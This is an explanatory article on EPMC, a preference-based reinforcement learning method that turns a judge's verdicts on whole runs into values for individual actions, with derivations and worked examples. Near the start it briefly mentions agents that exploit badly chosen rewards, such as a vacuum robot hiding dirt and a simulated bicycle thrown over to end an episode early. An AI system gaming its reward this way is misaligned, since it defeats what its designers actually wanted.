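# Every-visit Monte Carlo credit assignment from trajectory preferences

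## From a verdict on a whole run to the value of each step

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. The agent normally receives a number, the reward, after every action. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a judge, usually a person, instead says which of two complete attempts at a task went better, and the learning method has to work out from many such verdicts how good the individual actions were. Every-visit Monte Carlo credit assignment is one way to do this. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz introduced it in *EPMC* (2013), and Wirth's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), describes it at greater length.

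### States, runs and values

At each time step the agent is in a state *s*, a description of its situation, and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a next state, possibly at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A run, or trajectory, is the full sequence of states and actions in an episode: s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on up to the final state sₙ.

Where rewards exist, the return of a run is their sum:

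R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If every step gives a reward of −1, a run of three steps has a return of −3 without discounting (γ = 1) and −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71 with γ = 0.9. The reward-to-go from a step is the part of the return that the agent earns from that step onward.

The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, written π(a | s) for the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking *a* in *s* and then following the policy. It is an expectation because both the policy and the environment may be random. Q-values are especially useful because they make the policy simple to improve. In each state, the agent switches to the action with the highest Q-value. The new policy is at least as good as the old one, and the agent can then estimate Q-values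 for it and switch again.

The preference-based version keeps the states, actions and policy but removes the rewards. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) replaces them with ρ(τ₁ ≻ τ₂), the probability that the judge will prefer run τ₁ to run τ₂. It is a probability because judges make mistakes. The learner receives only a list of trajectory preferences, not ρ itself. Each preference records which of two runs the judge chose, without a score or a reason.

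### Why judges compare instead of scoring

One reason to give up numerical rewards is that they are hard to specify. In *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues observed that in many real domains numerical feedback is not readily available, or people make up the numbers to suit the algorithm. Wirth and colleagues list several ways in which made-up numbers go wrong. A vacuum robot rewarded when its camera sees no dirt may cover the dirt up. In cancer treatment, a patient's death ought to carry an infinitely negative reward, but the usual algorithms cannot process one, so the designer has to choose a finite value. Wirth points out that this choice fixes how many cured patients justify one dead patient.

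His thesis also has a milder case, in which the agent has to keep a simulated bicycle upright for 500 steps. A reward of 1 per upright step matches the goal exactly. A penalty for leaning seemed to suit the learning algorithm better, but the agent can exploit it by throwing the bicycle over at once, which ends the episode after a single penalty instead of hundreds of small ones.

A comparison requires none of these numbers. There is also decent evidence that people give comparisons more reliably than scores. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Across a variety of tasks, comparisons were less noisy per judgment and typically faster, but they also typically carried less information. The paper also analyzes the error each format would leave in the final estimate,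 and comparisons gave the smaller error when their noise was low enough.

Later studies mostly support the same conclusion about reliability. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts on painting agreed with one another more when they compared pictures than when they scored them, on all five dimensions tested. The gap was widest for overall impression, the dimension closest to a verdict on a whole run. AI judges seem to behave similarly. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), models judged records for arousal, dominance and valence (three dimensions of emotional response). A scale built from five models' comparisons matched the order of human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

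Speed is the weaker argument for comparisons. Participants in *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), who judged computer-generated gestures, finished each page about six seconds faster when comparing than when rating. But the eight participants in *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) were not significantly faster when comparing, partly because reading the captions took up much of the time in either format. Watching two long runs of an agent would probably take up much of the time too.

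Even so, judges do not always prefer the clip with the higher return. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) reports that five volunteers compared short clips of simulated behavior, with each clip's return printed above it as a tiebreaker. When the higher-scoring clip looked clumsy or indirect, most of them chose the other one. This can be seen as an argument for using preferences, since the volunteers cared about something the reward did not capture. But it complicates any method that treats a verdict as evidence about returns, because the "return" such a method recovers is whatever the judge valued.

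A judge could compare smaller things than whole runs. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues distinguish preferences between actions in the same state, between states, and between trajectories. A judge comparing two chess moves has to foresee how the game will go after each, whereas a judge comparing two finished games only has to look at the results. Wirth and colleagues therefore call trajectory preferences "arguably the least demanding" kind for the judge.

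That convenience makes learning harder. The learner has to work out which steps of a run were responsible for its outcome, which is called the temporal credit assignment problem. Similarly, a driver who arrives late knows that the trip was slow but still has to work out which turn was the mistake. Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same problem whenever rewards come late, but the learner can pass a number back along the run. A preference only compares two particular runs, so it is not obvious what to pass back.

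### Monte Carlo estimation when rewards are numbers

The method of Wirth and Fürnkranz adapts Monte Carlo estimation, which replaces an expectation with an average and is simple when the rewards are visible. To estimate Q(s, a), the agent performs many runs, records the reward-to-go each time it takes *a* in *s*, and averages the results. In the chapter *Monte Carlo Methods* of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto stress that the agent needs only experience of the environment, not a model of it. They also stress that each estimate depends on what happened up to the end of the run, not on other estimates. This second property makes the technique a natural starting point for preferences, since a judge of whole runs also waits for the end.

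An agent can take the same action in the same state twice in one run, which complicates credit assignment. Suppose a robot stands at a door and pushes. The door sticks and the robot rolls back. It returns to the door, pushes again, and the door opens, which ends the run. Each of the three steps (push, return, push) costs 1, and there is no discounting. The reward-to-go is −3 from the first push and −1 from the second.

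- First-visit Monte Carlo counts only the first occurrence in each run. Its estimate for pushing at the door is −3.
- Every-visit Monte Carlo counts all occurrences. Its estimate is (−3 − 1)/2 = −2.

Both estimates approach the true Q-value as visits accumulate, but they can differ on the same data. An exercise in the textbook has one state and one action; each step earns 1 and either returns to the same state, with probability *p*, or ends the run. The agent observes a single run of ten steps. First-visit estimation gives the state a value of 10, while every-visit estimation averages the returns 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1, which gives 5.5.

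The true value is the average length of a run, m = 1/(1 − p). A first-visit estimate is right on average after one run. An every-visit estimate from one run averages (m + 1)/2, which is too low whenever runs can last longer than one step. The error shrinks with more runs, because long runs contribute more visits, which raises the average. If T is the length of a run, the estimate tends to the mean of T(T + 1)/2 divided by the mean of T, which is m² / m = m. The every-visit method is therefore biased at first, but it uses all the evidence in each run.

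The preference papers use "first-visit" and "every-visit" more loosely than the textbook does. In Wirth's thesis, a first-visit method uses a run to value only its opening state and action, while an every-visit method also uses it to value the later states. By the textbook's definition, even first-visit estimation credits every state in the run, once each. In the preference method's name, "every-visit" therefore means that the method values later states as well as the first, and has little to do with repeated states.

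### Two runs from S to the goal

A small example makes the difference between rewards and verdicts concrete. An agent starts in state S and has to reach a goal. Every step costs 1, without discounting. It makes two runs:

- Run 1: S → A → B → goal (3 steps)
- Run 2: S → A → D → E → F → B → goal (6 steps)

States S, A and B each have two actions, and the two runs take different actions in all three. Only the choice in A makes a difference, because both actions in S lead to A and both actions in B lead to the goal. In A, one action leads straight to B and the other leads into the detour through D, E and F.

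| State | Run 1 goes to | Run 2 goes to | Reward-to-go, run 1 | Reward-to-go, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | A | A | −3 | −6 |
| A | B | D | −2 | −5 |
| B | goal | goal | −1 | −1 |

Suppose first that the learner can see the costs. In B the two actions correctly tie at −1. In A the direct action correctly comes out ahead, at −2 against −5, and the difference of 3 is the length of the detour. In S, run 1's action also appears to be better by 3, but this is wrong. The agent made a good choice after that action and a bad one after the other, and two runs are too few to separate the effect of the action from the effect of what followed.

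Over more runs, the apparent lead of one action over the other in S averages out, while the lead in A remains. Whichever action the agent takes in S, it arrives in A and chooses there by the same policy. If that policy picks each action in A half the time, both actions in S have a Q-value of −1 + (−2 − 5)/2 = −4.5.

### What the judge's verdict leaves out

Without the costs, we know only that a judge compared both runs and preferred run 1. Wirth names three kinds of information that we lose when such verdicts replace numeric rewards.

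He calls the first loss "aggregation". The judge evaluates only complete runs, so the learner has no information about single steps and can't fill in the table's reward-to-go columns. When each step had its own reward, the learner could separate what happened after B from what happened before it, and so could see that the two runs did equally well from B onward. It can't detect that tie from the verdict.

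Binarization is the loss of information about how much better one run is than the other. Run 1 was half as long as run 2, but the judge would have given the same verdict whether the detour passed through one state or a thousand. A learner weighing many verdicts therefore cannot tell narrow wins from overwhelming ones. This loss depends partly on what the judge is asked, since a judge can also say by how much one run is better. Wirth uses such graded preferences to find out how much the missing information matters. The experiments on scoring give some reason to doubt that people can state these grades reliably.

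Relativization, the third loss, means that there is no absolute scale. A return of −3 describes run 1 without reference to any other run, but the verdict that run 1 beat run 2 does not show whether run 1 was any good. If the agent makes a new run of four steps, the learner cannot rank it against the other two until the judge has compared it with them. Ten returns are enough to rank ten runs, while Wirth's experiments use a verdict on every pair within a batch, or 45 verdicts for ten runs.

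His thesis concentrates on aggregation, and the example shows why that is the hard part. From graded feedback, the learner would know that run 1 was three steps better, and from further comparisons it would know how both runs rank among others, but neither would single out A. The one verdict is consistent with run 1 having the better choice in S, A, B, or several of them.

Someone who knows the map can see that only the action in A made the difference, but the learner doesn't have the map. The older method of Fürnkranz and colleagues, preference-based approximate policy iteration (PBPI), would credit the first action, taken in S. Every-visit preference Monte Carlo (EPMC) also evaluates the actions in A and B, since both runs passed through those states. Another family of methods instead fits a reward to each step. EPMC therefore needs a rule for how much credit each of run 1's three actions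 should get from the single verdict.

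## The every-visit algorithm and the first-action method it extends

EPMC modifies PBPI but keeps much of its structure. Fürnkranz and colleagues published PBPI in 2012, a year after a preliminary version, *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*. They built on approximate policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr had proposed in 2003 for problems with numeric rewards. In that method, the agent tries every action in a sample of states, follows its current policy afterward, and averages the returns. The method treats the action with the best average as the correct one for that state. A classifier (a program that learns to assign inputs to categories) then learns to predict the correct action from a description of the state, and the trained classifier serves as the next policy.

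The classifier gets a training example from a state only if one action does significantly better than all the others. Suppose that in some state steering left and going straight work equally well, while steering right is much worse. The method discards the state, including the evidence against steering right. PBPI keeps partial results like this one by replacing the classifier with a label ranker, a model that learns from statements such as "*a* is better than *a′* in state *s*" and ranks all the available actions.

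### One iteration of PBPI

Wirth sets out PBPI for trajectory preferences roughly as follows:

1. Sample *k* states.
2. In each state, take every available action *n* times, and follow the current policy after that first action. With three actions, this produces 3*n* runs from each state.
3. Ask the judge to compare runs that began in the same state with different actions.
4. Turn each verdict into a statement about the first actions only. If a run that began with *a* beats a run that began with *a′*, add "*a* is better than *a′* in *s*" to the training data.
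5. Train the label ranker on these statements.
6. Adopt a new policy that picks the ranker's top action in each state, discard the training data, and start again.

Any single statement from step 4 may be wrong, because a run can win thanks to something that happened long after its first action. PBPI relies on repetition to average out these errors.

The ranker of Fürnkranz and colleagues contains a separate small model for each pair of actions, which means 3 models for three actions and 136 for seventeen. Each model votes on which of its two actions is better in the current state. Wirth writes the vote as a relative Q-value:

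Q_rel(s, a, a′) = 1 if Pr(a ≻ a′ | s) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

Here Pr(a ≻ a′ | s) is the estimated probability that *a* is better than *a′* in *s*. The score of an action is the sum of its votes:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_rel(s, a, a′), summed over all a′ ≠ a

An action's score is therefore the number of other actions it beats. If left beats straight and right, and straight beats right, the scores are 2, 1 and 0, and the agent goes left. These scores only order the actions. They do not estimate how much return each would bring. (Fürnkranz and colleagues used a slightly finer version, in which each model's vote is a number between 0 and 1.)

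### The two case studies

Fürnkranz and colleagues first tested whether the partial results were worth keeping on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and driving an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. A policy succeeded if it balanced the pole for more than 1,000 steps or got the car out in fewer than 75. They also varied the number of available actions from 3 to 17 by offering finer gradations of force.

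With more actions, one action rarely beats all the others. At nine actions, the classifier-based method could use only 27% of the sampled states in the pole task and 15% in the car task, while PBPI could use 78% and 54%. As the number of actions grew, PBPI's best success rate stayed roughly constant, while the classifier-based method's fell. A third version, which used a label ranker but trained it only on comparisons involving the best action, also fell behind PBPI. The advantage therefore seems to have come from the comparisons among the other actions rather than from the ranker itself.

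This experiment is weaker evidence about learning from judgments of runs than it might seem, because Fürnkranz and colleagues derived each action preference from average numeric returns rather than by comparing runs. They did this to allow a fair comparison with the older method.

The second case study came closer. It used a simulation of cancer treatment in which a patient has a tumor size and a level of toxicity, and the policy picks one of four drug doses each month for six months. A higher dose shrinks the tumor but raises the toxicity. Earlier work on this simulation had used numeric rewards, including −60 for a death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced these with a rule for comparing two runs:

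- A run in which the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies.
- If the patient survives in both, one run beats the other only if it is at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumor size, and better on at least one of them.
- Other pairs are incomparable and produce no preference.

For each pair of doses in a state, they simulated ten pairs of runs and recorded an action preference only if one dose won significantly more often. They trained on 1,000 simulated patients and tested on 200 new ones. The learned policy had a lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four constant doses, and the differences were statistically significant.

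So PBPI can learn a sensible policy using only comparisons of whole runs. But a formula made those comparisons, so they took no human effort and were perfectly consistent. Four doses form six pairs, and at ten comparisons per pair, each state required 60. Even with one state from each of the 1,000 training patients, a single iteration would need 60,000 comparisons, far more than any doctor would agree to make.

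### What PBPI leaves unused

The example with states S, A and B shows where the waste comes from. Because run 1 was preferred, PBPI wrongly treats its action in S as the better one. More runs from S would correct this mistake, but PBPI has to start runs in A to learn anything about A, the only state where the choice matters.

The same is true of every other state the agent needs to learn about, unless the ranker can generalize from similar states. The agent must therefore be able to start a run from any state. This is easy in a simulator, but someone training a real robot to keep its balance would have to repeatedly place it halfway through a fall, at the right angle and speed. Fürnkranz and colleagues called the need for such a simulator "a strong prerequisite" and hoped to remove it in later work.

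In a preliminary survey of the field, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) argued that PBPI needs many comparisons because each preference updates only a single pair of actions in a single state. Wirth's thesis describes two further inefficiencies. PBPI tries all actions equally often, including those that already look bad, and it throws away its old training data after every policy update.

### The EPMC loop

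EPMC addresses all of these problems, mainly by using states in the middle of a run. One iteration goes like this:

1. Draw one start state.
2. Generate *n* runs from it.
3. Have the judge compare every pair of runs, which takes n(n − 1)/2 verdicts.
4. For each pair, find the overlap states, meaning the states that both runs visited. Wherever the two runs took different actions in such a state, derive an action preference from the verdict.
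5. Move the stored relative Q-values toward these new estimates.
6. Compute a new policy from the stored values and start again.

The main innovation is step 4. When two runs reach the same later state and take different actions there, they provide the same kind of comparison that PBPI can get only by starting both runs in that state. EPMC needs only one start state per iteration because the runs also provide information about the states they pass through, and the stored values keep the results of earlier iterations.

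An overlap state provides weaker evidence than a deliberate restart. In PBPI, the two runs differ by design only in their first action, and any later differences arise by chance. In EPMC, the runs' actions may differ in many overlap states, and a single preference between the runs covers them all. The probabilistic credit rule gives each action preference less weight when the runs share more states, while the numeric rule scales it by how much of each run remained.

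Adding a third run to the example shows how a batch of runs can separate good choices from irrelevant ones. S and B each have two actions, called "first" and "second".

| Run | Action in S | Action in A | Action in B | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | direct | first | 3 |
| 2 | second | detour | second | 6 |
| 3 | second | direct | second | 3 |

The judge prefers run 1 to run 2. These runs differ in all three states, so EPMC derives three action preferences, of which only the one in A is correct. The judge also prefers run 3 to run 2. Those two runs took the same actions in S and B, so EPMC derives a preference only in A, which is correct. Runs 1 and 3 are equally long, so a judge who cares only about length has no reason to prefer either. The direct action in A now has two wins, while the actions wrongly preferred in S and B have one each. From the same three runs, PBPI would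 have derived only the incorrect preference in S.

### How the agent chooses actions during a run

Overlap states are only useful if the runs take different actions in them, so EPMC needs a rule for generating such runs. The agent follows its current best policy except in states that an earlier run of the current iteration has visited. There it draws an action from an exploration policy, a variant of the EXP3 algorithm, which favors promising actions but keeps trying the others. The run ends when the agent reaches a final state or a maximum number of steps.

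In the example, suppose run 1 passed through S, A and B. During run 2, the agent explores in S and again in A, where it happens to take the detour. D, E and F are new, so the agent follows its policy there. In B, it explores again.

The agent does not explore everywhere because the credit rule can attribute a bad run only to choices in overlap states, the states that both runs visited. Suppose the agent had also explored in D and wandered in a circle before moving on. Run 2 would have lost partly because of that choice, but D is not an overlap state, so the choices in S, A and B would have been blamed instead. The probabilistic rule therefore assumes that the agent acts optimally outside the overlap states, so that nothing that happens there can explain which run was preferred. The agent does not know the optimal policy, so EPMC uses the best policy it has found so far. Early in learning,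 this policy may be a poor substitute and could send the agent in circles in D even without exploration.

The rollout rule also breaks this assumption in two places. When the agent generates the first run of an iteration, there are no earlier runs, so it explores in every state. Wirth does this deliberately to give every action a chance of appearing. But the first run can then contain experiments in states that no other run visits. With *n* = 2, this affects every comparison, since one of the two runs is always the first.

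The other problem appears with larger batches. The agent explores in any state that an earlier run visited, but the credit rule applies to one pair of runs at a time. If runs 3 and 7 both visit a state and run 5 does not, the agent may experiment there during run 7. When the judge compares runs 5 and 7, that experiment lies outside their overlap but may still decide the result. Both problems make individual action preferences less reliable than the assumption suggests, but they aren't necessarily serious, because the errors can average out over many comparisons.

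#### A discrepancy between the text and the pseudocode

Wirth's thesis describes the rollout rule in two ways that do not quite agree. According to the text, an agent that revisits a state within an iteration chooses a different action from the one it took before. In the pseudocode, the agent draws its action from the exploration policy, which can produce the same action again.

If the exploration policy gives one action a probability of 80% and two others 10% each, two independent draws match about two-thirds of the time. A pair of runs with matching actions yields no action preference for that state, so in this case EPMC would learn from far fewer overlap states than the text implies.

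However, the agent can't always follow the text, because all *n* runs of an iteration begin in the same state. With ten runs and three actions, some runs must share a first action. Even if the agent spreads its choices as evenly as possible (four, three and three), only 33 of the 45 pairs differ in their first action.

Repeating actions also makes it easier to tell which difference between two runs mattered, an advantage the thesis does not discuss. In the table above, the comparison of runs 2 and 3 pointed to A because the agent had repeated its actions in S and B. If two runs differ in every state they share, the verdict cannot show which difference was important. The pseudocode therefore seems to be the better guide to the method, but anyone reproducing the results would need to check which version the experiments used.

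### A table instead of a ranker

PBPI stores what it has learned in a label ranker, whereas EPMC uses a plain table with an entry for each state and pair of actions. When an iteration produces a new estimate for an entry, EPMC moves the stored value part of the way toward it:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × estimate from this iteration

The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. For example, if α is 0.1, the table holds 0.5 for a pair of actions, and the new estimate is 0.8, the entry becomes 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.53.

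Under this rule, the influence of old estimates fades gradually. With α = 0.1, an estimate keeps about 35% of its original influence after ten further updates of the same entry. Some forgetting is desirable because a relative Q-value depends on the policy the agent follows afterward. For example, an action may have looked bad only because the agent used to choose poorly in the next state.

The entries are also more informative than PBPI's votes of 0 or 1 because they can take intermediate values, so a weakly supported preference counts for less than a strong one. Under the probabilistic rule, an entry is the probability that one action is better than the other, and under the numeric rule, it is an estimate of how much better.

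Wirth chose a table because he wanted to measure the effect of credit assignment alone. A neural network can extend what it learns in one state to similar states, which would have made it hard to tell whether an improvement came from the credit rule or from the network. However, EPMC with a table learns nothing about a state until two runs have passed through it and taken different actions there, whereas PBPI's ranker can make predictions about a state it has never seen.

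### Comparisons per iteration

Wirth counts how many verdicts each method requests in one iteration. PBPI compares every pair of actions *n* times in each of *k* states. For |A| actions, this comes to

k × |A|(|A| − 1)/2 × n

With *k* = *n* = 10 and three actions, the first-action method needs 10 × 3 × 10 = 300 comparisons. EPMC compares every pair among its *n* runs, so it needs 10 × 9/2 = 45. The number of runs falls from 300 to 10.

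The figure of 300 is a low estimate for PBPI because it assumes that the judge compares each run with only one run for each competing action. Comparing all ten runs for each action with all ten for every other action would take 3,000 verdicts. The largest experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues used 200 states and up to 200 rollouts, for which the formula behind the 300 figure gives as many as 120,000 verdicts.

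EPMC's count grows with the square of *n*, so it could in principle overtake PBPI's. Dividing both formulas by n/2 shows that EPMC needs fewer verdicts as long as n − 1 is less than k|A|(|A| − 1), which is 60 in this case. EPMC would therefore need more verdicts than PBPI only with more than 61 runs per iteration.

The 45 verdicts are also not independent, because they all come from the same ten runs, and one lucky run can win nine comparisons. Many of the verdicts are predictable, since a consistent judge who prefers run 1 to run 2 and run 2 to run 3 will also prefer run 1 to run 3. Such a judge could rank all ten runs with about 25 comparisons, which would determine the rest.

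EPMC uses fewer verdicts per iteration, but it may not need fewer overall, because the two methods do different amounts of work in an iteration. PBPI uses 300 verdicts to build a complete new policy, while EPMC uses 45 to adjust some entries in a table and may need many more iterations. Wirth and Fürnkranz also noted in their preliminary survey that the methods are not directly comparable, since only PBPI generalizes across states.

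### Three papers and one name

The name EPMC has changed meaning. The thesis chapter on the method draws on three papers that Wirth and Fürnkranz published in 2013. They presented the earliest, *Learning from Trajectory-Based Action Preferences*, at a robotics workshop in May of that year.

*A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-Based Feedback* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2013) appeared in October at a data analysis symposium in London. It contains the probabilistic rule, the table and the modified EXP3 policy. The name EPMC comes from another paper, *EPMC*, which appeared at the Asian Conference on Machine Learning the same year and uses the numeric rule. Its abstract compares the new method with "a closely related algorithm" that uses a probability theorem, which is the method from the London paper. In 2013, then, EPMC referred to the numeric method rather than the probabilistic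 one.

Wirth's 2017 thesis uses the name EPMC for the shared framework, which consists of the loop, the rule for generating runs and the table. The probabilistic and numeric rules become two options for step 4. In the thesis's terms, a 2013 claim that EPMC outperforms an earlier method for crediting later states therefore means that one version of EPMC outperforms the other.

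## Probabilistic credit among the states both runs visited

EPMC must turn a preference between two runs into an action preference for each state that both visited. A run can win despite several poor choices, so the probabilistic rule of Wirth and Fürnkranz estimates the probability that the winner's action was better, rather than giving it full credit everywhere. In Wirth's thesis, this estimate depends only on the number of states that the two runs share.

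### The assumptions

Suppose the judge prefers run 1 to run 2, and the runs have *k* overlap states. Wirth calls an overlap state decisive if the winning run took the better action there. The learner does not know how many of the *k* states are decisive, let alone which ones. Writing *p* for the number of decisive states, Wirth assumes the following:

- The reason for the verdict lies in the overlap states, as long as the agent follows an optimal policy everywhere else.
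- In a decisive state, the winner's action is better with probability 1.
- A run that takes the better action in *p* of the *k* overlap states wins with probability *p*/*k*. With the better action in three of four shared states, for example, it wins 75% of the time.

Before the verdict comes in, Wirth assigns each overlap state a prior probability of 1/2 of being decisive. He treats the states as independent, so learning whether one is decisive would reveal nothing about the others.

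### Deriving the rule

The aim is to find the probability that a particular overlap state is decisive, given that run 1 won.

1. Before the verdict, the number of decisive states behaves like the number of heads in *k* tosses of a fair coin. With C(k, p) for the number of ways to choose *p* states out of *k*, this gives Pr(p) = C(k, p) / 2ᵏ.

2. Bayes' theorem shows how the verdict changes these probabilities: Pr(p | win) = Pr(win | p) × Pr(p) / Pr(win). Here Pr(win | p) is *p*/*k* by assumption, and Pr(win) is 1/2 because nothing favors either run in advance. The result is Pr(p | win) = (p/k) × C(k, p) / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

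3. If exactly *p* of the *k* states are decisive, the chance that a particular state is one of them is *p*/*k*.

4. Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 3 and adding up over all values of *p* gives Pr(decisive | win) = Σ (p/k)² × C(k, p) / 2ᵏ⁻¹.

5. This sum equals 2/k² times the average of *p*² over *k* coin tosses. That average is the variance plus the square of the mean, or k/4 + k²/4 = k(k + 1)/4. Therefore:

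Pr(decisive | win) = (k + 1) / (2k)

With three shared states, the numbers look like this:

| Decisive states | Probability before the verdict | Probability after the verdict | Chance that a given state is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up gives 0 + 1/12 + 4/12 + 3/12 = 2/3, which matches the formula.

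EPMC uses this number to estimate the probability that the winner's action is better than the loser's. It assigns the remaining probability, (k − 1)/(2k), or 1/3 in this case, to the loser's action being better. The rule therefore assumes that the two actions are never equally good.

### An equal split of one half

The winner's action gets less credit when the runs share more states:

| Overlap states (*k*) | Estimate for the winner's action | Excess over 1/2 |
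|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

An estimate of 1/2 would mean that the learner knows nothing about which action is better, so the excess over 1/2 is what the verdict contributed. Wirth does not describe his rule as a way of dividing credit, but rearranging the formula shows that it is one:

(k + 1) / (2k) = 1/2 + 1/(2k)

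For each verdict, the rule divides a total credit of 1/2 equally among the *k* states, whatever the value of *k*, so each winning action's estimate exceeds 0.5 by 1/(2k). If two runs share 100 states, each winning action gets an estimate of 0.505, barely above the 0.5 that represents no information.

A simpler model also leads to the same formula. In it, a single overlap state, drawn at random, settles the verdict, and the run that took the better action there wins. A run with the better action in *p* of the *k* states then wins with probability *p*/*k*, as Wirth assumes. Any given state has a 1/*k* chance of having settled the verdict, in which case the winner's action there was better. Otherwise the verdict doesn't depend on that state, and the probability remains 1/2. The overall probability that the winner's action in a given state was better is therefore 1/*k* + (1 − 1/*k*) × 1/2 = (*k*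 + 1)/(2*k*).

In the random-draw model, (k + 1)/(2k) is the probability that the winner's action was better in a given shared state, while the probability that this choice of action caused the preference is 1/k. Wirth and Fürnkranz, in their preliminary survey, described the rule as giving the probability that a choice of action caused the preference. But with three shared states the estimates add up to 2, and the probabilities of being the single cause can't add up to more than 1.

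### The example with S, A and B

In the earlier example, run 1 beat run 2 and took a different action in S, A and B, so each of those three actions gets an estimate of 0.667. This is too high in S and B and too low in A, the only state where the choice matters.

Fixing this takes many verdicts. Suppose the agent generates many pairs of runs. In each pair, the two runs take opposite actions in S, A and B, and chance decides which run takes which action. The run that goes directly from A to B always wins, so the direct action gets 0.667 every time. In S, the winner takes the first action in about half of the pairs, so that action's estimates are a mixture of 0.667 and 0.333 and average about 0.5. The same happens in B.

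The learner now has the right ranking: a clear preference for the direct action in A and no preference elsewhere. But the number for A stays at 0.667, however many verdicts come in, although the true probability that the direct action is better is 1. For a fixed number of overlap states, the average works out to

1/2 + (2w − 1) / (2k)

where *w* is the action's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. A stored entry is therefore really a win rate squeezed toward 1/2, and it is not safe to read it as a probability that one action is better. An entry of 0.55 could belong to an action that won all its comparisons between runs with ten shared states, or to one that won 55% of its comparisons between runs with only one.

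EPMC's gradual updates add some noise. With one verdict per iteration and a learning rate of 0.1, the entry for A rises from 0.5 to about 0.61 after ten updates, while the entries for S and B typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.04. Chance can still mislead the learner early on. After four pairs, the probability that the same action in S has won every time is one in eight, and the learner would then have as much evidence about S as about A. This may help explain why the probabilistic rule needed several verdicts per iteration in two of Wirth's three test tasks.

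#### Which states count toward *k*?

Runs 2 and 3 show an ambiguity in what counts as overlap. They differ only in A, so the direct action there must explain run 3's win, and its estimate should be 1. However, Wirth defines the overlap as all the states that both runs visited, including those where they acted identically. By that definition *k* is 3, and the direct action's estimate is only 0.667.

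If both runs took the same action in a state, that state cannot be decisive, so giving it a prior probability of 1/2 makes little sense. It would be better to count only the states where their actions differ.

### From pairs of actions to one value per action

The table now contains a number for each pair of actions, but the agent has to choose a single action. If there are only two actions, it can take the one with the higher number, but with more it has to combine several comparisons. PBPI's count of wins would treat 0.51 and 0.99 as equally good.

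Wirth instead uses a formula from a method called pairwise coupling:

Pr(a | s) = 1 / [ Σ 1/Pr(a ≻ a′ | s) − (|A| − 2) ]

The sum runs over all the other actions a′, and |A| is the number of actions. Price, Knerr and colleagues derived the formula in *Pairwise Neural Network Classifiers with Probabilistic Outputs* (1994) for a system that reads handwriting on French checks. They trained a small network for each pair of the 27 kinds of character, 351 networks in all. Each network estimated which of two characters an image showed, and the formula turned these estimates into a probability for each character.

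The derivation assumes that exactly one character is correct. Let P(i) be the probability that character *i* is correct. If we know that the answer is either *i* or *j*, the probability of *i* is r(i, j) = P(i) / [P(i) + P(j)], so 1/r(i, j) = 1 + P(j)/P(i). If there are *K* characters in total, summing this over every *j* other than *i* gives (K − 1) + [1 − P(i)]/P(i), which simplifies to (K − 2) + 1/P(i). Solving for P(i) gives the formula.

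Suppose an agent can go left, straight or right, and the judge has given one verdict for each pair of actions:

- Left beat straight when the runs shared two states, so the estimate is 0.75.
- Left beat right when the runs shared three states, so the estimate is 0.667.
- Straight beat right when the runs shared five states, so the estimate is 0.6.

For simplicity, we can enter these estimates directly instead of moving the stored values gradually. With three actions, |A| − 2 is 1:

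| Action | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 / (1/0.75 + 1/0.667 − 1) | 0.545 |
| Straight | 1 / (1/0.25 + 1/0.6 − 1) | 0.214 |
| Right | 1 / (1/0.333 + 1/0.4 − 1) | 0.222 |

The agent correctly goes left. The values add up to 0.982 instead of 1 because the three estimates are not perfectly consistent. Wu, Lin and Weng point out in *Probability Estimates for Multi-class Classification by Pairwise Coupling* that users of the formula have to normalize its results for this reason. Normalizing does not change which action ranks first.

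A more serious problem is that right comes out slightly ahead of straight, although straight won their only direct comparison. This happens because straight lost to left by 0.25 to 0.75, while right lost by only 0.333 to 0.667. The difference reflects only how many states the runs happened to share, not a judgment that straight lost by more.

The same effect can change the agent's choice. Suppose X beats both Y and Z with estimates of 0.55, and Y beats Z with 0.95. The formula then gives Y a higher value (0.44) than X (0.38). If X was compared with Y and Z mostly in runs with long overlaps, and Y with Z mostly in runs with short ones, the agent could choose the wrong action.

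Pairwise coupling is probably better than counting wins. In one simulation by Wu and colleagues, where all the possible answers had similar probabilities, counting wins found the most likely answer less often than Price and colleagues' formula did. Assuming exactly one correct answer is less natural for actions than for handwriting, since two routes may be equally short, but this does little harm if the agent only needs to rank the actions. For example, when all three actions are equally good, each gets a value of 1/3.

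### Is the chance of winning really *p*/*k*?

Under the random-draw model, this assumption is reasonable when one choice settles the result and the learner does not know which one. The example with S, A and B is similar, except that A always settles the result.

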